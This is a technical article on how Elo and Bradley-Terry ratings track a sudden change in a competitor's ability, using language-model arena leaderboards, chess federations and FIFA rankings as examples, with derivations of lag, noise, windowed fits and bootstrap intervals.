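# How Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings respond to abrupt changes in a model's ability

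## Pairwise ratings and what counts as an abrupt change

Elo and Bradley-Terry are two methods for turning the results of head-to-head contests into one rating per competitor. Chess federations use such ratings for players, and public arenas use them for language models. In these arenas, a visitor types a question, reads two anonymous answers side by side and votes for the better one. If a model becomes much stronger overnight, how soon its rating reflects the change depends on how the rating is calculated and on whether the stronger model kept its old name.

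*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960.

### The win probability and the 400-point scale

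A comparison, from here on, means one head-to-head result: a game in chess, a vote in an arena. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single ability and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two abilities. With ratings R_A and R_B on the usual scale, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

The 400 is a chess convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1. Statisticians prefer natural logarithms and write the same formula as σ((R_A − R_B) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function and s = 400 / ln 10, about 174 points.

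| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

When rating leads are added, the corresponding odds multiply. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 above C, A's odds against C are 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that the whole model can be derived from this multiplication rule, which makes the rule its main assumption. The model therefore cannot represent a competitor that beats a strong opponent and regularly loses to a weak one. Near an even match, each point of lead adds about a seventh of a percentage point to the win rate, so small leads are very hard to detect from a handful of results.

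### Two ways to estimate a rating

An Elo rating is a running estimate. After each comparison the new rating is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie, and the expected result comes from the formula above. The K-factor, K, sets how far one result can move the rating.

A model rated 1000 has an expected result of 0.36 against one rated 1100. With K = 20, it gains 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points if it wins, moving to 1012.8, and its opponent drops by the same amount to 1087.2. If it loses, it drops only 7.2 points. When both ratings are right, these changes cancel on average, because 0.36 × 12.8 equals 0.64 × 7.2. An Elo rating drifts only when the actual win rate differs from the expected one, as it does after a jump in ability. How quickly the rating catches up with the new ability depends on K.

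A Bradley-Terry fit takes the whole record at once and looks for the abilities under which the recorded results would have been most probable. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows the convention of Chatbot Arena, the best-known of the public platforms. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the abilities from running off to extreme values, its fit maximises

Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

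The sum runs over all comparisons, p is the model's probability that the first competitor beats the second, and y is the result, again with one half for a tie. With only two competitors, you can find the maximum by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons against B, the sum peaks at p = 0.64, and A's lead is 174 × ln(64/36), about 100 points.

The two methods are closely related. The derivative of one comparison's term in that sum with respect to A's ability is y − p, the result minus the expected result. An Elo update is therefore a small gradient ascent step on the same likelihood, using a single comparison. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only if the expected result follows the logistic curve. Elo himself used the normal curve, which is close to the logistic curve.

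Elo and Bradley-Terry differ in how they treat the timing of results. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) describes Elo as this kind of climb with a fixed step size. A surprising result moves the rating as much after ten thousand comparisons as after ten, and the influence of old results fades. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ignores when results occurred. Given who met whom, win totals carry all the information about the strengths, which Hamilton and colleagues list among the properties that lead to the model.

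Suppose a model wins fifty comparisons and then loses fifty, all against the same steady opponent. A Bradley-Terry fit rates the two equal, and would do the same if the losses had come first. Elo ratings depend on the order. With K = 20 and the opponent's rating fixed, a model that starts level with the opponent ends roughly 200 points below it if the wins come first, and roughly 200 points above it if the losses do.

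*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which used a community arena to rank models in Basque, gives the assumption that a model's performance stays constant as one reason for the popularity of Bradley-Terry scoring. That assumption is sensible for a model that really is constant, and ignoring its old results would discard useful evidence. The assumption fails when a model's ability changes abruptly. Below, "pooled fit" means a Bradley-Terry estimate that gives every recorded comparison equal weight, whatever its date. After an abrupt change, a pooled fit mixes results from what are in effect two different competitors.

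### Only differences count

Both methods determine only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating leaves every predicted win rate the same, so no amount of comparison data can determine where zero should be. Papers set the zero point by different conventions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, sets the average model at 1000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adds 1500 to every score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fixes one reference competitor at zero, and warns that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted".

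Readers of leaderboards still subtract ratings from different boards. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints weekly tables from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. In *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), its table for 16 to 22 November, the leader of the general board had a rating of 1527, and the leader of the front-end board, where models build web pages, had 1824. The 297-point difference is meaningless because each board has its own scale.

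If every model on a board gained 100 points of ability at the same time, no rating would change. If only one model improves, the other models' ratings can change too. Suppose a board keeps its average rating at 1000 and has ten equally able models, one of which then improves by 100 points. Once the ratings have caught up, that model is rated 1090 and the other nine are rated 990, though none of the nine got worse. To tell which model changed, an observer needs an anchor, a competitor known not to have changed.

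### Three kinds of jump

A jump here means a change in true ability that is complete within a few comparisons. Time is measured in comparisons, which accumulate quickly on a busy board. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, had 20,779 votes on the general board in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 9 to 15 November and 27,193 a week later, a rise of about 38 an hour. At that rate, a provider that swaps one model for another within minutes produces a jump, while one that moves users across gradually over a week spreads the change over more than 6,000 comparisons.

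The effect on the rating depends mainly on whether results from before the jump still count toward it. That depends on how the model got stronger.

A model may have changed while its name stayed the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, say that providers continuously update hosted language models without explicit version changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the forms a change can take: further training, quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision), distillation into another model, or a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed before the user's text). Some of these are more likely to lower ability than to raise it.

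Silent changes are not rare. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, over more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with openly published weights, where users might expect more stability. The method looks for shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to a single piece of output. It can detect a change without showing whether the model got better, worse or neither, so the 37 cases are not a count of abrupt changes in ability.

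Arenas can have the same problem. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) sorted the 129 models in Chatbot Arena's public log for May 2023 to August 2024 into 33 dated snapshots that vendors publish as fixed, 73 models with fixed open weights, and 23 names whose underlying model could change. They also cite evidence that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than in March. When a stronger model replaces the one behind such a name, the platform adds the new votes to the old ones unless it learns of the change and opens a new entry.

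A model can also improve without any change to its weights, for example when someone gives it a search tool, writes a better prompt, or lets it use more computation on each answer. The gain can be large. On the front-end board for 9 to 15 November, IT之家 lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1772 with the "xHigh" effort setting and at 1715 with "High". This 57-point gap is well outside the ratings' margins of 10 and 8 points. The gain can also be tiny. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 on the general board for 5 to 11 October at 1504 with its high setting and 1498 without. The two pairs involve different models and settings, so they don't cleanly measure the effect of effort, but they show that the same model can have quite different ratings.

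Whether a system keeps its old results after such a gain depends on how the leaderboard lists it. Arena lists these effort settings as separate entries, so each has its own record. If a provider raises the effort behind an existing entry, the old votes stay attached, just as they do after a silent change of weights. Fixed weights do not rule out such changes. Chen and colleagues point out that a provider can serve a fixed version with a different system prompt, decoding setting or answer limit, and they checked for this by looking for trends in the length of each model's answers. If a user adds tools to a model at home, no arena vote involves the stronger system, so the gain does not affect the rating.

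In the last and most familiar case, a new model arrives under a new name, rated far above its predecessor. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered the front-end board at 1751 in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家, while Qwen 3.8 Max stood at 1670. The new entry had 1,797 votes of its own and inherited no results from the older model. Its margin of 16 points either way reflects the small number of votes and will narrow as more come in. The 81-point gap is a jump between two Alibaba models, so neither model's rating has to move that far.

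The hard case for a rating is therefore a model that gets stronger while its entry stays the same, whether through new weights or a better set-up around the old ones.

### The running example

The running example is one such case. A model is compared with opponents whose ability equals its own and stays constant, and the model and all its opponents are rated 1000. The model wins 50% of its comparisons until its true ability suddenly rises by 100 points, to 1100. Nobody announces the change, and the model keeps its name. Immediately after the change, its rating is still 1000, but it now wins 64% of its comparisons.

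A 100-point jump is large on a current leaderboard. The top ten models on Arena's general board for 16 to 22 November were rated between 1501 and 1527, so a 100-point gain would put the tenth-placed model at 1601, 74 points above the leader. The jump is less extreme when compared with the field's progress over time. Chen and colleagues found that the average rating of the models in Chatbot Arena's monthly votes rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. At that pace, an overnight gain of 100 points equals about six months of the field's progress.

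The example is simpler than real data in several ways. The steady field anchors the scale, so a rating of 1000 means the same thing throughout. Equal opponents also make the jump easier to see. Against a field 200 points weaker, the same gain would raise the win rate from 76% to 85%, an increase of nine percentage points instead of fourteen. Finally, every comparison in the example has a winner. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, voters declared a tie in 18.7% of comparisons and rejected both answers in another 17.0%, so more than a third had no winner.

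Even under these conditions, the first results after the jump are weak evidence that the model has improved. The improved model wins an average of 6.4 out of ten comparisons, up from 5, but an unchanged model would win six or more by chance over a third of the time.

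## How an Elo rating follows a sudden jump

In the running example, the improved model wins 64% of its comparisons while the Elo formula still predicts 50%. With K = 20, each win against an equally rated opponent adds 10 points and each loss subtracts 10, so the rating gains 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 10 = 2.8 points per comparison on average. At that constant rate, the rating would reach 1100 after about 36 comparisons, but the gains shrink because a higher rating raises the expected result and each win then adds fewer points.

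### How the gap closes

Let g be the gap between the model's true ability and its rating, and suppose for now that the opponents' ratings stay fixed at 1000. On average, each comparison changes the model's rating by K times the difference between its true win rate and the win rate its rating predicts. Near an even match, the logistic curve is nearly straight, with a slope of 1/(4s) per point. A gap of g points therefore makes the true win rate about g/(4s) higher than predicted, and the rating rises by an average of about K × g/(4s) per comparison.

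Each comparison thus removes the same fraction of whatever gap remains. The fraction is K/(4s), or 2.9% at K = 20. After n comparisons,

remaining gap ≈ initial gap × e^(−n/τ), where τ = 4s/K

Here τ is the time constant, the number of comparisons needed to close about 63% of the gap. On the usual scale it is about 695/K, or about 35 comparisons at K = 20. Szczecinski takes this formula from Gomes de Pinho Zanco and colleagues (2024), who analysed Elo ratings in round-robin tournaments.

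Closing 90% of the gap takes τ × ln 10 comparisons, which simplifies to 1600/K because s = 400/ln 10. At K = 20 that is 80 comparisons, whether the jump is 50 points or 100. The straight-line approximation slightly underestimates the number of comparisons because the true curve flattens as the model pulls ahead of its opponents. The exact curve gives about 85 comparisons for a 100-point jump.

The formula counts only the model's own comparisons. On a board of 30 models with random pairing, each model takes part in one of every 15 comparisons, so a model reaches 80 after about 1,200 comparisons on the whole board.

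### Why the rating never settles

Even a correctly rated model moves up or down by K/2 after every comparison with an equal, because the result is a win or a loss and the expected result is one half. These moves have variance K²/4. Meanwhile the pull toward the true ability shrinks every existing deviation by the factor 1 − K/(4s), which removes a fraction of about K/(2s) of the variance at each comparison. In the long run the two effects balance. If V is the long-run variance, then

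V × K/(2s) = K²/4, so V = sK/2

The square root of V is the standing noise, the typical distance between the rating and the ability long after any jump. For the running example, the two formulas give these values:

| K | Time constant (comparisons) | Half the jump | 90% of the jump | Standing noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 120 | 400 | 19 |
| 20 | 35 | 24 | 80 | 42 |
| 32 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 53 |

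Gemini 4 Argon receives 38 votes an hour on Arena's general board. At that rate, an Elo rating with K = 20 would recover 90% of the jump in about two hours, while one with K = 4 would take ten and a half hours.

The noise also makes it harder to tell from two ratings which player is stronger. Because both ratings fluctuate, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(sK), about 59 points at K = 20. (Szczecinski's paper gives 90 for this case, which does not follow from his formula.) Szczecinski suggests requiring a lead of one standard deviation before calling one player better, which corresponds to a probability of about 84% that the player is better. In the March 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, neighbours among the top 20 players were less than 20 points apart. The required lead is 53 points at K = 16, which Szczecinski takes as FIDE's smallest K, and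 would be 42 even at K = 10. The gaps in the list are therefore too small to show with confidence which of two neighbours is stronger.

Elo ratings also have a small bias. Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, simulated two players and found that the ratings overstate the stronger player's lead on average, although the average predicted win rate is correct. Because the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows, overestimating the lead raises the predicted win rate by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The average lead must therefore be slightly too large for the average predicted win rate to be correct. In the running example with K = 20, the bias is about 1.4 points, which is negligible compared with the noise of 42.

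### Why no K gives both speed and calm

A larger K shortens the time constant and raises the variance in the same proportion, so their product is 2s² for any K. The number of comparisons needed for 90% recovery, multiplied by the square of the noise, is therefore about 139,000. With noise of 10 points, 90% recovery takes about 1,390 comparisons, and halving the noise quadruples that number.

Luck averages out only over many win-or-loss results, and right after a jump nearly all the available results come from the old version of the model. An Elo rating in effect averages over roughly the last 8s/K comparisons, so a lower K includes more of the record. The update can't distinguish a lucky streak from an improvement, so it responds to both at the same speed.

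At K = 32 the rating recovers quickly, but a 100-point rise is less than two standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is roughly normal, an unchanged model will have a rating of 1100 or more about 3% of the time. At K = 20 this happens less than 1% of the time, and at K = 4 practically never. Ratings inflated by luck also take time to fall back. At K = 20, a rating that has drifted 40 points too high needs about 35 comparisons to lose 63% of the excess, so checking the leaderboard again an hour later does not provide independent evidence. Any alarm based on the rating has to allow for both the size of the noise and how long it lasts.

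A high K also exaggerates leads, because noise spreads the ratings out. In a simulated league, Szczecinski found that leads predicted results best when divided by about 1.13 at K = 20 and 1.45 at K = 60. A 100-point lead at K = 60 was therefore best treated as a lead of about 69 points.

Averaging Elo ratings over time reduces noise but slows the response to a jump. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that when abilities are constant and the step size suits the length of the record, time-averaged ratings approach the true abilities about as fast as the best known methods that process the whole record at once, apart from a logarithmic factor. After a jump, though, the average still includes ratings from before it. With K = 20, publishing the mean of the model's last 500 ratings reduces the noise from 42 points to about 15, but recovering 90% of the jump takes about 485 comparisons instead of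 80. A plain Elo rating with a lower K would do roughly as well.

### Where the approximation breaks down

An Elo rating follows a jump more slowly when the model's opponents are much weaker or stronger than it is. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p)/s, where p is the chance of winning, so the curve is steepest at an even match and almost flat when one side nearly always wins. If the model in the running example had faced opponents 400 points weaker, the same 100-point jump would have raised its win rate from 91% to 95%. At K = 20, its rating would at first have climbed by 0.75 points per comparison instead of 2.8. The rating would have been just as noisy, because lopsided pairings weaken the random moves and the corrective pull equally.

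No single comparison can move an Elo rating by more than K points, so the straight-line formula fails for very large jumps. For an 800-point jump at K = 20, the formula predicts an average first move of 23 points, but the actual average is 9.8. Matchmaking also matters far more for jumps this large than for moderate ones. If the model keeps meeting opponents at its old level, 90% recovery takes about 900 comparisons, because by the end it wins nearly every comparison and each win adds little to its rating. If the platform instead pairs it with opponents at its current rating, 90% recovery takes about 106 comparisons.

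Cortez and Tossounian show that when abilities are constant, the distribution of Elo ratings approaches a single long-run distribution exponentially fast. The constant in their bound grows exponentially with the distance of the starting ratings from zero. They explain that some growth of this kind is unavoidable because of the same cap on step size. A rating that starts very far away needs time proportional to the distance just to get back into the normal range.

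The derivation held the opponents' ratings fixed, but in ordinary Elo they lose every point that the model gains. When the model gains 90 points over 80 comparisons against different opponents, each opponent loses a little over one point, which hardly matters. But a single opponent that plays all 80 comparisons ends up near 950, and the model stops near 1050. The difference between them is correct, but both ratings are 50 points off.

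A closed board eventually spreads this loss evenly over all the other models. Before that, the models that played the improved one are underrated, and they win points back from models that never played it. How fast these errors even out depends on which models play each other. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti quantify this with the spectral gap of the pairing schedule, which measures how quickly a result between two models affects everyone's rating. If two groups of models seldom meet, the improved model's group stays underrated for a long time after the jump. The spectral gap is zero if the groups never meet, and their ratings then can't be compared however much data is collected. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti also show how to choose pairing probabilities that maximize the spectral gap.

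### Simulated leagues and six years of football

Szczecinski tested the formulas on 30 simulated players whose abilities had a standard deviation of about 120 points. He paired the players at random and repeated the whole league 200 times. K was 60 in one version and varied at random among 10, 20 and 30, averaging 20, in the other.

| Average K | Predicted variance | Simulated variance | Predicted noise (points) | Simulated noise (points) |
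|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,740 | 1,762 | 42 | 42 |
| 60 | 5,220 | 5,807 | 72 | 76 |

The formula is nearly exact at K = 20 and about 5% too low for the noise at K = 60. The average path of the ratings also followed the exponential curve well. As a rule of thumb, Szczecinski treats the average rating as settled after two to three time constants. This means 70 to 104 matches at K = 20 and 23 to 35 at K = 60. (The paper prints 35 to 50 for K = 60, although its time constant there is only 11.6 matches.)

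These players had constant abilities and wrong starting ratings, so the simulation contains no jump. It is still evidence about how Elo responds to a jump, as long as ability stays constant afterwards, because the update uses only the current ratings and the latest result. A model that has just improved by 100 points is therefore in the same position as a newcomer whose starting rating is 100 points too low.

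Robbins, in *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*, ran simulations of the same type. In a large population where everyone started at 1500 and true abilities had a standard deviation of 200 points, a higher K made the error fall faster but level off at a higher value. With K = 10, the error was still falling after 250 rounds. The straight-line formula predicts that the initial error would be nearly gone by then, since 250 rounds is more than three and a half time constants. The wide spread of abilities probably slowed the decline by making many pairings lopsided. The choice of K made almost no difference to how well the ratings ordered the players in the first 50 rounds. Later, the correlation between ratings and abilities passed 0.98 with K = 10 but stayed just under 0.95 with K = 40.

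Robbins also simulated a season as short as the NFL's, with 30 teams playing 17 games each. With K = 20, the average error at the end was still more than 100 points. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since 17 games are only half a time constant, after which 61% of the initial gap remains.

Szczecinski found the same shortage of matches in the world ranking of men's national football teams. FIFA, the sport's governing body, has used an Elo-style formula since 2018, with a wider scale (s is about 260 points) and a K that depends on the importance of the match. Using 5,719 matches from June 2018 to July 2024, he counted how many time constants each team had played. By 2020, no team had played one full time constant. By 2024, 80% of teams still had not, and 98% had played fewer than two.

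Szczecinski attributes this mainly to weak teams, which miss the high-stakes matches where K is large. They play few matches, and some of these, such as friendlies, have a K of only 5 or 10, which gives a time constant of 208 or 104 matches. The 211 member teams played an average of only about 54 matches each in Szczecinski's data. A weak team that suddenly became good in 2019 could have had an outdated rating for years.

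An observer can check for this lag in match results without knowing anyone's true ability. Szczecinski fitted the rating differences to the match outcomes and found that the teams performed as if they were about 45% further apart than their ratings indicated. Noise alone would have made them seem closer together instead. If results are consistently more lopsided than the ratings predict, the ratings are probably still catching up.

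### What the proofs cover when abilities change

The 1600/K rule is based on an approximation that simulations support. Most rigorous results assume constant abilities. Cortez and Tossounian prove that the average error of the settled ratings shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K as K decreases, which agrees with the variance formula. They leave changing abilities as an open problem.

Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains*, proves results for one version of that problem. Before each comparison, the true abilities and the pairing probabilities may change at random, independently of the results so far. Abilities stay within a known range, and a correction after each update keeps the ratings inside the same range. The drift, Δ, is an upper limit on the expected movement of the abilities between one comparison and the next. (It combines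 the squared size of the movement with a multiple of its absolute size.)

Write η for K/s, the step size in natural-log units, which is 0.115 at K = 20. Once the starting error has faded, Zanetti's bound on the expected squared error, summed over all players, is

Δ/κ + 2η²/κ

κ is a contraction rate, the fraction of the squared error that each comparison is guaranteed to remove on average. It is proportional to η and to the spectral gap of the pairings. The first term is the error from lag, which falls as the step size grows, and the second is the error from noise, which rises. Their sum is smallest when η = √(Δ/2), so the best K grows with the square root of the drift, and a leaderboard with four times the drift should use twice the K. No fixed K is right for a model whose ability stays constant for months and then jumps, because a K that suits the constant months is too small just after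 the jump, and one that suits the jump makes the rating needlessly noisy the rest of the time.

The bound is useful for this kind of reasoning about proportions, but it predicts the actual error poorly. For 30 players who are all equally likely to meet, with K = 20 and abilities within about 174 points of the average, the noise term alone permits a typical error of about 1,200 points per player, far more than the range allows. In Szczecinski's simulated league, the typical error was 42 points.

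Zanetti uses the bound to derive two guarantees that hold with high probability and treat abrupt changes differently. The first concerns the ratings at a single moment. It requires a limit on how far abilities can move in one step, and the guaranteed accuracy gets worse as that limit rises. Some such condition is unavoidable, because just after a 100-point jump no result yet reflects the change and every rating system is about 100 points wrong. A guarantee that covers every moment must therefore allow for the largest jump that can occur.

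The second guarantee concerns how close the ratings, averaged over a long period, are to the average of the true abilities over the same period. Zanetti points out that it allows abilities to change abruptly on occasion, as long as the expected drift is small. His examples are a player's form over a season and tennis players who do better on one court surface than another. A rare jump adds little error to a long average. At K = 20, the lag after a 100-point jump totals 100 × 35, or about 3,500 points, over the comparisons that follow. Averaged over 10,000 comparisons, that is about a third of a point each.

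The average does little to help anyone notice a jump, because it can be accurate to a third of a point even when the rating was far too low during the 80 comparisons that mattered.

Zanetti also requires differences between possible states of the board to fade over time, at a rate at least twice the step size, which excludes many upgrades. At K = 20, the difference between two boards' true abilities would have to shrink by at least 23% with every comparison. A lasting upgrade that arrives at random is far from meeting this condition. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving at each comparison, the condition holds only for K below 0.09.

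An upgrade on a fixed date avoids that trouble because every possible version of the board changes in the same way. The full size of the jump then counts toward the drift at that comparison. Zanetti notes that his arguments still work if the limits vary over time, so the jump adds one large term to the expected squared error, and its effect is multiplied by 1 − κ at each later comparison. This amounts to a proof that Elo recovers from a single jump at least exponentially fast, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. In the 30-player case above, a model might need about 3,700 comparisons of its own for the bound on the squared error to fall by 63%, while the straight-line approximation gives 17. Nobody has proved that a rating with K = 20 will probably catch up with a 100-point jump in close to 80 comparisons.

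### How chess federations choose K

Chess federations change K over a player's career. According to Robbins, FIDE gives new players a K of 40 and lowers it to 20 after 30 rated games. Once a player's rating reaches 2400, K drops to 10 and stays there even if the rating later falls.

| Stage in FIDE's rules | K | Games to recover 90% of a jump | Standing noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 rated games | 40 | 40 | 59 |
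| Afterwards | 20 | 80 | 42 |
| Once the rating has reached 2400 | 10 | 160 | 29 |

The schedule makes sense for new players. A new player's first rating may be hundreds of points off, and 30 games at K = 40 remove about 82% of the error before the lower K starts to reduce the noise. Robbins's simulations support starting with a high K and lowering it later. According to Szczecinski, the international volleyball federation also bases K on the number of matches played.

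These rules depend on how long someone has played or how high their rating has been, neither of which indicates that their ability has just changed. A grandmaster who suddenly loses strength must play 160 games before their rating reflects 90% of the decline, four times as many as a beginner would.

When people know the date of a likely change, they can adjust ratings for it. The American sports site FiveThirtyEight did this for professional football, where teams change their players between seasons. Before each season, it moved every team's rating a third of the way back toward 1505, so a team that had finished at 1535 started again at 1525. It also used betting odds on how many games each team would win, which added information that past results could not contain.

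On a language-model leaderboard, a K schedule like FIDE's would let a newly listed model's rating adjust quickly. A model that changed silently under an old name would already have thousands of comparisons and therefore the lowest K, so its rating would adjust slowly. The operator could raise K or restart the rating when the model changed, but only if they knew about the change. Glicko, a later rating system, takes larger steps when the current rating is more uncertain, but a long and regular record makes that uncertainty small, so its steps would be small too.

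## How a Bradley-Terry fit to the whole record responds

A pooled fit gives old results full weight indefinitely, so the model's rating after a silent change is a blend of its old and new abilities.

### How old results dilute a jump

At the fitted rating, the model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, because the derivative of the likelihood is zero there.

Suppose the model in the running example has 10,000 comparisons on record when its ability rises by 100 points, and then takes part in 1,000 more. It wins about 5,000 of the old comparisons and 640 of the new ones, or 51.3% of all 11,000. Since its opponents are rated 1000, the fit gives the model a rating of about 1009, although its ability is now 1100.

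With n old comparisons and m new ones,

fitted gain ≈ true gain × m/(n + m)

This is a straight-line approximation again. The exact curve gives the following values for n = 10,000:

| New comparisons | Fitted gain (points) | 95% margin (points) | Time at 38 votes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±6.8 | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 9 | ±6.5 | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 49 | ±4.9 | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 90 | ±2.1 | 110 days |

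The fit needs about 10,400 new comparisons to show half the jump and about 95,000 to show 90% of it. An Elo rating with K = 20 needs about 80 comparisons to show 90%, however long the record is. The number of new comparisons a pooled fit needs grows in proportion to the number of old ones, so the ratings of the models with the most votes respond most slowly. If Gemini 4 Argon's ability had jumped when it had 27,193 votes, a pooled fit would have taken about a month to show half the jump.

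The blend also distorts the ratings of models whose ability never changed. Suppose a newcomer of ability 1000 joins after the jump and meets the improved model in a tenth of its comparisons. It loses those comparisons at the rate expected against a model rated 1100, but the fit rates the improved model at 1009. The newcomer's rating therefore ends up about 9 points too low.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

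The margin of error that leaderboards publish with each rating does not reveal the problem. Near an even match, the standard error of a rating fitted to n comparisons is 2s/√n, or about 347/√n points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. After 1,000 new comparisons in the running example, the interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 15 points, which excludes both the old ability (a gain of 0) and the new one (a gain of 100).

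The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the same mixture of old and new comparisons were repeated. It does not include the gap between this blended estimate and the model's present ability. After 10,000 new comparisons, the margin of error has shrunk to less than 5 points, but the rating is still 51 points too low.

Bootstrapping, a common way to compute such intervals, doesn't help. It builds many artificial records by sampling results from the real one with replacement, and refits the ratings to each. About 10,000 of the 11,000 results in each artificial record come from before the jump, so nearly every refit again gives a gain close to 9 points. Sampling whole blocks of 1,000 consecutive results would widen the interval, but its upper end would still be only about 27 points. The interval would widen because some artificial records would contain the block from after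 the jump two or three times and others not at all.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example in which the bootstrap assigns high confidence to a wrong ranking for a different reason. The example simulates 10,000 games among five players whose win rates do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The second-strongest player would beat the third-strongest 60% of the time, but the two never meet. The third-strongest plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. The second-strongest plays only the strongest and the fourth-strongest. It nearly always loses to the strongest and beats the fourth-strongest 70% of the time. Since the fourth-strongest is almost level with the weakest, the fit gives the second-strongest only a small lead over the weakest and so ranks it below the third-strongest.

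Converted to points, the bootstrap interval for that lead was about 125 to 203, while the third-strongest player's was about 726 to 813. The intervals are far apart and in the wrong order. Abilities in this example are constant, so it doesn't test jumps, but the bootstrap fails for the same reason, which is that resampling reproduces any mismatch between the record and the model.

### Fitting only recent results

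The simplest remedy is to give each version of a model its own entry. After 1,000 new comparisons, a fit to those alone gives a gain of 100 points, with a margin of about 22 either way, while a fit to the whole record gives a gain of 9, with a margin of 6.5. The wider margin is correct. The formula for the margin also matches the 16 points that Arena's front-end board published for Qwen4 Max, which had 1,797 votes.

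Giving the changed model a new entry discards its old results, so the new rating is more accurate only once the noise in the new results is smaller than the error of a rating that blends old and new results. This takes about a dozen comparisons for a 100-point jump and about 300 for a 20-point change. The operator also has to know that the model changed.

An operator without this knowledge can use a sliding window and fit only the last W comparisons of each model. The standard error is then 347/√W points. After a jump in ability, the rating moves almost linearly to its new level, covering half the change after W/2 new comparisons and all of it after W.

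This makes it possible to compare windows with K-factors. The variance of a windowed rating is 4s²/W and that of a settled Elo rating is sK/2. The two are equal when

W = 8s/K, or about 1,390/K

| K | Equally noisy window (comparisons) | Noise of both (points) | 90% of the jump, Elo | 90% of the jump, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 347 | 19 | 400 | 313 |
| 20 | 69 | 42 | 80 | 63 |
| 32 | 43 | 53 | 50 | 39 |

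An Elo rating with K = 20 is thus as noisy as a fit to the model's last 69 comparisons. The windowed fit shows 90% of a jump in ability somewhat sooner, but Elo responds faster at the start, showing half the jump after 24 comparisons instead of 35. A drawback of the window is that the rating falls when a lucky streak drops out of it, even if the model's recent results are no worse than before.

Exponential weights avoid that sudden drop. A comparison of age a, counted in comparisons, gets a weight of e^(−a/τ), so the newest gets a weight of 1. Such a fit is as noisy as an unweighted fit to 2τ comparisons, and after a jump its remaining gap shrinks like e^(−n/τ). With τ = 4s/K, the Elo time constant, it matches Elo in both noise and lag. Near an even match, Elo therefore approximates an exponentially weighted Bradley-Terry fit with less computation. The weighted fit, however, solves for all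 ratings together, so errors don't pass gradually from one opponent to the next as they do in Elo.

Choosing the window length involves the same trade-off between noise and lag as choosing K. Suppose a model takes part in N comparisons and jumps once, by J points. If the aim is to predict results as well as possible on average, balancing the two costs gives a window of about

W = (2s/J) × √(3N)

For the running example, with N = 11,000 and J = 100, the best window is about 630 comparisons, which leaves 14 points of noise. If a jump happens only once in 100,000 comparisons, the best window grows to about 1,900. An operator who tunes the window for average accuracy will therefore choose a longer one when jumps are rare, and each jump will take longer to show.

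Very short windows can also make the fit impossible. A model that won every comparison in its window has no finite rating, because a higher rating always makes those wins more probable. A unique fit exists only if every way of splitting the competitors into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other.

### Smoothing over time

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by weighting results instead of discarding them. To estimate the ratings on a given date, the method weights every result by how close it is to that date, adds up the weighted wins for each pair, and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the totals. The weights follow a smooth curve, called a kernel, that never reaches zero, so if the whole record is enough to determine the ratings, it is enough on every date.

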